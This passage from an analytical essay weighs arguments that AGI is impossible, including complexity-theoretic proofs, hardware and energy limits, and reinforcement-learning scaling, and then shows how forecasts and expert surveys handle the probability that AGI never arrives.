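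Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems decoys, which seem human only until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and even that the brain's computations may all be fast. They argue that the hard part is finding the right program. They also accept that AGI is possible in principle, so they do not claim that a law of nature forbids it.

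### Any distribution, or the human one

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out a serious gap in the proof. The description of Dr Ingenia's task defines *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learns how people behave might fail on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 4 doesn't work.

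The proof is valid if the method must work on every such distribution. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which computer scientists had long accepted.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also mean that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The mathematics stays the same when photographs replace situations and their labels replace behaviours. Yet computers have classified these photographs well since 2012. The proof would also mean that computers can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

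Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, look for the same features in every part of a picture. Guerzhoy compares the error to a familiar one about logic puzzles. Telling whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables. Someone who claims that a particular list is hard must show that it isn't an easy case.

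According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues answer that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly, not completely arbitrary ones. He replies that these still include a great deal that no person would ever do, such as producing labels with a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random.

A defender could say that people can run a hash function by hand, so human behaviour includes unlearnable patterns after all. Guerzhoy notes that the problem may become easy if the examples include the person's written steps. If the examples omit those steps, another person couldn't learn the pattern either, so failing to learn it doesn't make a machine less capable than a human.

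Nobody has proved whether learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

### Children, evolution and language models

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn to talk and act like the people around them from a limited number of examples, in about two decades. Dr Ingenia may use any method, including copying whatever a child's brain does.

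Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has already shaped children's brains, so most of the search was done before birth. But evolution didn't have astronomical resources either. Perhaps 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had tried a different program, together they would have covered all programs up to about 130 bits long. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits. Evolution must have found the brain by improving on what already worked, and that succeeds only on problems with a helpful structure.

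Evolution had one advantage over Dr Ingenia in that it didn't have to match anyone's existing behaviour. People who build AGI have the same advantage, because their machine must be able to do what people do but can do it differently. Chess programs that learned by playing against themselves, for example, beat every human without imitating human moves. So even a repaired proof would leave some routes to AGI open.

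Because the theorem's standard is so low, van Rooij and colleagues' claim that present systems fail to meet it also looks doubtful. They apply their argument to language specifically. A language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of possibilities, so a random guess would almost never match what a person wrote. Models match it far more often. One finite system can't refute the theorem itself, which is about how difficulty grows with *n*.

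*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar argument about mathematics. It says that complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs, and that by this measure, discovering them is as hard as the definition of the problem allows. This difficulty applies to a method that has to decide every possible statement. Mathematicians work on a tiny and unusual selection of statements, and in 2026 AI models proved several that people had failed to prove for decades.

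### Moving data and buying chips

Tim Dettmers, a professor and AI researcher known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, bases his case against AGI on physics and cost. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that people who expect AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it happens on chips.

A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that multiply them. As transistors shrink, multiplying becomes more efficient, but moving the numbers doesn't improve at the same rate. According to Dettmers, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is why chips have a small, fast memory next to the processor and larger, slower ones further away, though all of them use the same technology. Memory already takes up most of a modern chip. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily build a chip that did 10¹⁹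 operations a second, but most of its circuits would sit idle waiting for data.

He also thinks GPUs, the processors that train nearly all large models, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he argues, designers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. Chips went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and there isn't much left to cut. He expects improvements in connecting many chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

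Dettmers's third argument is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, six gains take a million times as much. Developers could keep going at a roughly steady cost while chips were rapidly getting cheaper. Without cheaper chips, their costs grow exponentially too, and he expected this approach to last one or two more years.

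In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of people's code and text, so he isn't dismissing AI in general.

The point about data movement is sound, but the claim about GPUs is too strong. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 does about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and its H100 of 2022 does about 1.4 trillion, so efficiency more than tripled at the same precision. Dettmers has also predicted limits too early before. A reader's comment on *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* quotes an older forecast in which he expected computing to hit hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years".

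Diminishing returns don't rule out AGI by themselves. If each gain takes ten times the resources of the last, AGI is feasible if it is two gains away but not if it is twenty away. Dettmers doesn't estimate how many gains AGI would require. Like Newcomb, he also assumes that the best known designs are close to the best possible ones. He says that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal.

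Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers counts a machine as AGI only if it can also do physical work, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition. Dettmers expects robots to have little impact because data about the physical world costs too much to collect and many of the remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, aren't worth automating. But a lack of demand for a robot doesn't make it impossible to build.

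### Unused capacity

Dan Fu replied within a week. He works for Together AI, which sells computing power for AI and so benefits if people expect more computation to be worthwhile. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, large training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' computing capacity, and finished models often use less than 10 percent when answering users. The models of 2025 also lagged behind the hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and hadn't yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest ones.

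If training uses 20 percent of the hardware's capacity, perfect software would make it five times faster. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't be enough for even one further gain if each gain takes ten times as much computation as the last. Some of the unused capacity may also be impossible to recover, because circuits often sit idle when data can't reach them quickly enough, as Dettmers points out. Fu gives good reasons to expect progress beyond Dettmers's deadline, but he doesn't show that the computation needed for each gain will stop rising.

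### The cost of reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives figures for one kind of diminishing return. Developers have recently improved models in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The other is letting a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers, which takes more computation each time someone uses it.

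Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord found that matching the improvement from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. By other estimates, matching a hundredfold increase in ordinary training, roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next, takes about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Because reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning, Ord infers that it would have to grow about a millionfold to provide a step of that size.

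Developers could make large increases at first because they started from very little. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, so he thinks most further gains from this approach will come from longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once, but every answer costs about 100 times as much when a model reasons 100 times longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. If that cost fell tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase would be offset in two years. Both arguments could be right, since the best models may be very expensive to run when new and cheap soon afterwards.

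Ord's figures are a reason to doubt that developers can reach AGI just by spending more on reinforcement learning. They are not an argument that AGI is impossible, because they cover only one method and a better method would change them.

### What 20 watts can do

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature can require more power than that for general intelligence. Dettmers argues for a limit on the grounds that human brains can't get any bigger, because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to feed two bigger brains, her own and her baby's. That limit doesn't apply to a computer, which can draw on a power station.

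By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 20-watt machine at that temperature can therefore erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Estimates of how much the brain computes differ by a factor of a million or more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Spread over about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a 2015 essay, Dettmers estimated that matching the brain would take at least 10²¹ operations a second.

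The higher figure can't be a literal count of the brain's operations, at least if they resemble a computer's. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers, keeping a 16-bit answer and discarding the inputs erases 16 bits. Doing this 10²¹ times a second would take at least 46 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. The estimate makes more sense as the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology in detail, which may be far more than its intelligence requires. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes vastly more computation than doing the sums. Steven Byrnes criticised the estimate in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, and in December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident than ever in the main part of his criticism.

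An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and uses 700 watts. A machine built from such chips would therefore need far more chips and power under one estimate of the brain's computation than under the other.

| | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10²¹ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, fully used | 1 | 1 million |
| Power | 700 watts | 700 million watts |
| Electricity per hour at $0.10 a kilowatt-hour | 7 cents | $70,000 |
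| Chips at 20 percent use | 5 | 5 million |

If the lower estimate is right, developers already have more than enough computation but don't know how to use it. A thousand H100s running at 20 percent of their peak speed could perform a human lifetime's 10²⁴ operations in about two months. If the higher estimate is right, a machine equal to one person would need as much power as a city. Developers could build it, but running it would be extremely expensive until chips improved.

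Forethought compares the 10²⁹ operations projected for training GPT-6 with the 10²⁴ that human learning takes, a 100,000-fold difference. It takes this as evidence that software can improve enormously, and estimates that better software could be worth about a trillionfold increase in computation. The comparison is a little unfair to machines, because a baby's brain benefits from evolution, which the human figure leaves out.

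An H100 uses about 15 million times as much energy for its multiplications as Landauer's minimum. Engineers may never get chips close to that minimum, since reliable circuits need a safety margin and moving data also takes energy. But the brain also has to move data and cope with noise, and if the lower estimate is right, it does about 35 times as many operations per joule as an H100.

The speed of light is another physical limit. Light travels about 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz clock, so distant parts of a large computer can't respond to each other within a tick. This can't rule out AGI, because the brain works with signals that travel at roughly 100 metres a second at most, about 3 million times slower than light. The other obstacles Dettmers describes, such as the price of chips, slow memory and the limits of current number formats, are features of present hardware,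 though they could still delay AGI for a long time.

### Evidence from 2026

Dettmers predicted that progress would soon slow down. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that progress at the company had sped up.

In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff used the models. METR also said the report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

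Faster progress at one company counts against Dettmers's forecast, but that pace may not last. If more of the gains come from more expensive training and longer reasoning, developers could still run into the problem Ord describes.

In October, Epoch AI found that AI models failed to match a new training method that people had invented. This is a reason to doubt that AI will soon remove these obstacles by itself, but it isn't evidence of a physical limit on intelligence, because the brains of the people who invented the method run on 20 watts.

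## How much probability a forecast should give to never

Most forecasts of when something will happen spread all their probability over dates. If it might not happen at all, the forecaster has to hold some probability back. Call this share *p*, the probability of never. Let *G*(*t*) be the chance that the thing arrives by time *t*, assuming that it arrives at some date. Then

P(arrival by *t*) = (1 − *p*) *G*(*t*).

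If a forecast gives probability *p* to artificial general intelligence never arriving, the probability it gives to arrival by any date can't rise above 1 − *p*. That probability is (1 − *p*)*G*, where *G* is the probability of arrival by that date, assuming it arrives eventually. If *p* is 0.2, the forecast reaches 50 percent only when *G* reaches 0.625. If *p* is more than one half, the forecast never reaches 50 percent, so it has no median date.

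There are two ways for a technology never to arrive. Let *e* be the chance that a law of nature excludes it, and let *u* be the chance that nobody ever builds it even though the law permits it. Then

*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*u*.

A galaxy-sized collider and a perpetual motion machine both have a *p* close to 1, because *u* is high for the collider and *e* is high for the perpetual motion machine. News about budgets could change the forecast for the collider but would be irrelevant to the one for the perpetual motion machine. As with gold-making, *p* also depends on how the forecaster words the goal.

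### Why *p* should stay below 1

If energy is conserved, nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine of the first kind, so it is tempting to set *p* to exactly 1. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that would be a mistake. They were writing about possible disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, that scientists consider extremely unlikely. An argument gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

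P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. When an argument concludes that something is impossible, the whole probability of it happening comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

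Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Long arguments are more likely to fail. A safety analysis of one collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the danger was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failing.

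The background theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about. The chemists who thought that elements never change did not know about radioactive decay either.

The argument against perpetual motion is less likely to be flawed than a single biomedical paper, because it is short and many experiments support its main premise. Ord and colleagues note that independent arguments also reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to be wrong. Even a flaw in the conservation of energy might not help an inventor build such a machine, just as the expansion of the universe doesn't. Both factors in the second term are therefore tiny for perpetual motion, but not zero.

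The difference between a tiny probability and zero hardly matters to a patent examiner, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from evidence. A forecaster who starts by giving "never" a probability of 1 would have to keep it there even if working machines went on sale. Suppose the forecaster instead gives the machine a 1 in 10 million chance of being real. Passing a test that a real machine would always pass, and a fake would pass one time in a hundred, would raise this only to about 1 in 100,000. Passing five such tests would raise it to 99.9 percent, provided their errors were independent, unlike those of OPERA's first two neutrino measurements.

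### Three illustrations

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not measurements or anyone's published forecast.

| | Chance that nature permits it | Chance that someone builds it, if permitted | Chance that it ever arrives | Probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion machine of the first kind | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% |
| Faster-than-light warp drive | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 99.5% |
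| AGI | 99 in 100 | 91 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 10% |

The first column is not simply the chance that the known argument against the technology fails, because there may be other obstacles. For example, something else might still prevent a warp drive even if the quantum inequalities turned out not to apply to some new kind of matter.

With these numbers, a warp drive is 50,000 times as likely as a perpetual motion machine, because the case against it is much weaker. Someone who finds that case stronger might put the chance that nature permits a warp drive at 1 in 1,000. The probability that one is never built would then rise from 99.5 to 99.99 percent, which would change few decisions.

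For AGI, doubt about the arguments has the opposite effect and raises *p*. Ord and colleagues point out that allowing for error also lowers probabilities that are very close to 1. The existence argument could have an unnoticed flaw, so the table leaves 1 percent for exclusion by physical law. The other 9 points of *p* cover the possibility that people could build AGI but never do, because of cost, a lasting ban or the collapse of civilisation. Raising the chance of exclusion to 5 percent would make *p* about 14 percent. A forecaster who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI has already arrived would set *p* to zero.

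### What waiting can show

Suppose a forecaster starts with *p* = 0.1 and expects an even chance of arrival within fifty years if the technology is going to arrive at all. Fifty years pass without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of never is now

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *G*)] = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

It may be easier to imagine 100 possible histories. In 10 of them the technology never arrives, and in 45 it arrives within the fifty years. Once those years have passed without it, the forecaster can cross out the 45. The technology never arrives in 10 of the remaining 55, or 18 percent.

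Half a century of failure has therefore less than doubled the probability of "never". Failure is strong evidence for "never" only if the forecaster was confident of early success. If *G* had reached 0.9 by then, the same calculation would give "never" a probability of 53 percent.

Waiting is even weaker evidence that a physical law rules out the technology. A technology will never arrive if physics forbids it or if nobody bothers to build it, so waiting raises the probability of each explanation by the same factor. If the initial 10 percent consisted of 1 percent for a physical law and 9 percent for neglect, fifty years without the technology would raise these to about 1.8 and 16.4 percent.

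In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson did this calculation for AGI, counting from the start of AI research in 1956. He gave a 20 percent weight to AGI being impossible and assumed that otherwise each year brought some chance of success, which fell as failures accumulated. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the weight on "impossible" rose only to 23 percent by the end of 2020. With first-year chances in his preferred range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, it rose to between 21 and 29 percent. It reached 67 percent only with a first-year chance of 1 in 10. Davidson considered such a large increase implausible and took it as a reason to reject such an optimistic starting assumption.

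A long record of failure can mislead even a forecaster who updates correctly. Someone in the year 300 might have given gold-making a 10 percent probability of never and, if it was possible, an even chance of success in each period of 500 years. By 1800, that person's heirs, following the rule correctly, should have raised the probability of never to about 47 percent. Physicists made gold less than a century and a half later.

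A physical argument such as Carnot's can justify much more confidence than a list of failed attempts, because it also applies to machines that nobody has tried and leads to other predictions that people can check.

### "Never" in older surveys

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41 percent chose "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* notes that many of them were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

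The wording also affected how many people answered "never". On the same day, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. 21 percent answered "never" when the question was about the brain's basic mental steps, and 14 percent did when it was about the brain's architecture.

Müller and Bostrom published those results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Of the 170 participants, 2 ticked "never" for the 10 percent chance, 7 for the 50 percent chance and 28 for the 90 percent chance.

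Under the mixture formula, a forecast levels off at 1 − *p*, so someone who answered that the chance will never reach 90 percent has a *p* of at least 10 percent. By this reading, 28 people, or 16.5 percent, gave "never" a probability of at least 10 percent, and 7 gave it at least 50 percent. If everyone answered consistently, the average *p* was between 4 and 18 percent.

Some respondents answered inconsistently. On another question, nearly 18 percent agreed that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine. Those people should have ticked "never" for all three dates, but only 2 respondents ticked it for the first.

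Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median year for a 90 percent chance, 2075, describes only the people who gave a year. Counting the 28 who answered "never" as later than any date would make the median later. They also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes wars and collapses from *u*. Most respondents came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted, so the sample wasn't typical of AI researchers.

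### Surveys that leave no room for never

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116.

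Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them. This smooth curve always approaches 100 percent eventually, so the method sets *p* to zero for everyone. The curve can also differ from the answers it is fitted to. In an example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, one respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. That reduced the probability of a later date or never from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

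Adamczewski found that other curves hardly changed the combined forecast, so the published dates don't depend much on the choice of curve. But the raw answers suggest that some respondents had "never" in mind. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 90 percent chance of automating every occupation, respondents gave a median answer of 100 years and a mean of about a million. A few must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps because that was the closest they could get to "never".

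*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI consciousness and warns of a similar problem. Respondents to one version of its question couldn't select "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

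Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone can share that doubt and still give no probability to never, if they are certain that a different approach will work.

### The latest figures

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts,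 expected it in 2047.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute had first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median answer was 80 percent in both groups. Multiplying the probabilities attached to the experts' dates by 80 percent gives a rough forecast without the assumption.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
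|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional forecast passes 50 percent around 2058, eight years after the headline date. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The remaining 20 percent includes the probability of never, but also the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 and the probability that it exists by then but most of the panel refuses to call it AGI. In the table, the remaining probability halves between 2065 and 2100, from 40 to 20 percent. If it kept halving every 35 years, AGI would be certain to arrive eventually and *p* would be zero. If progress stopped for good in 2100 and the panel always recognised AGI, *p* would be 20 percent. The published medians fit either possibility, because the institute asked only about this century.
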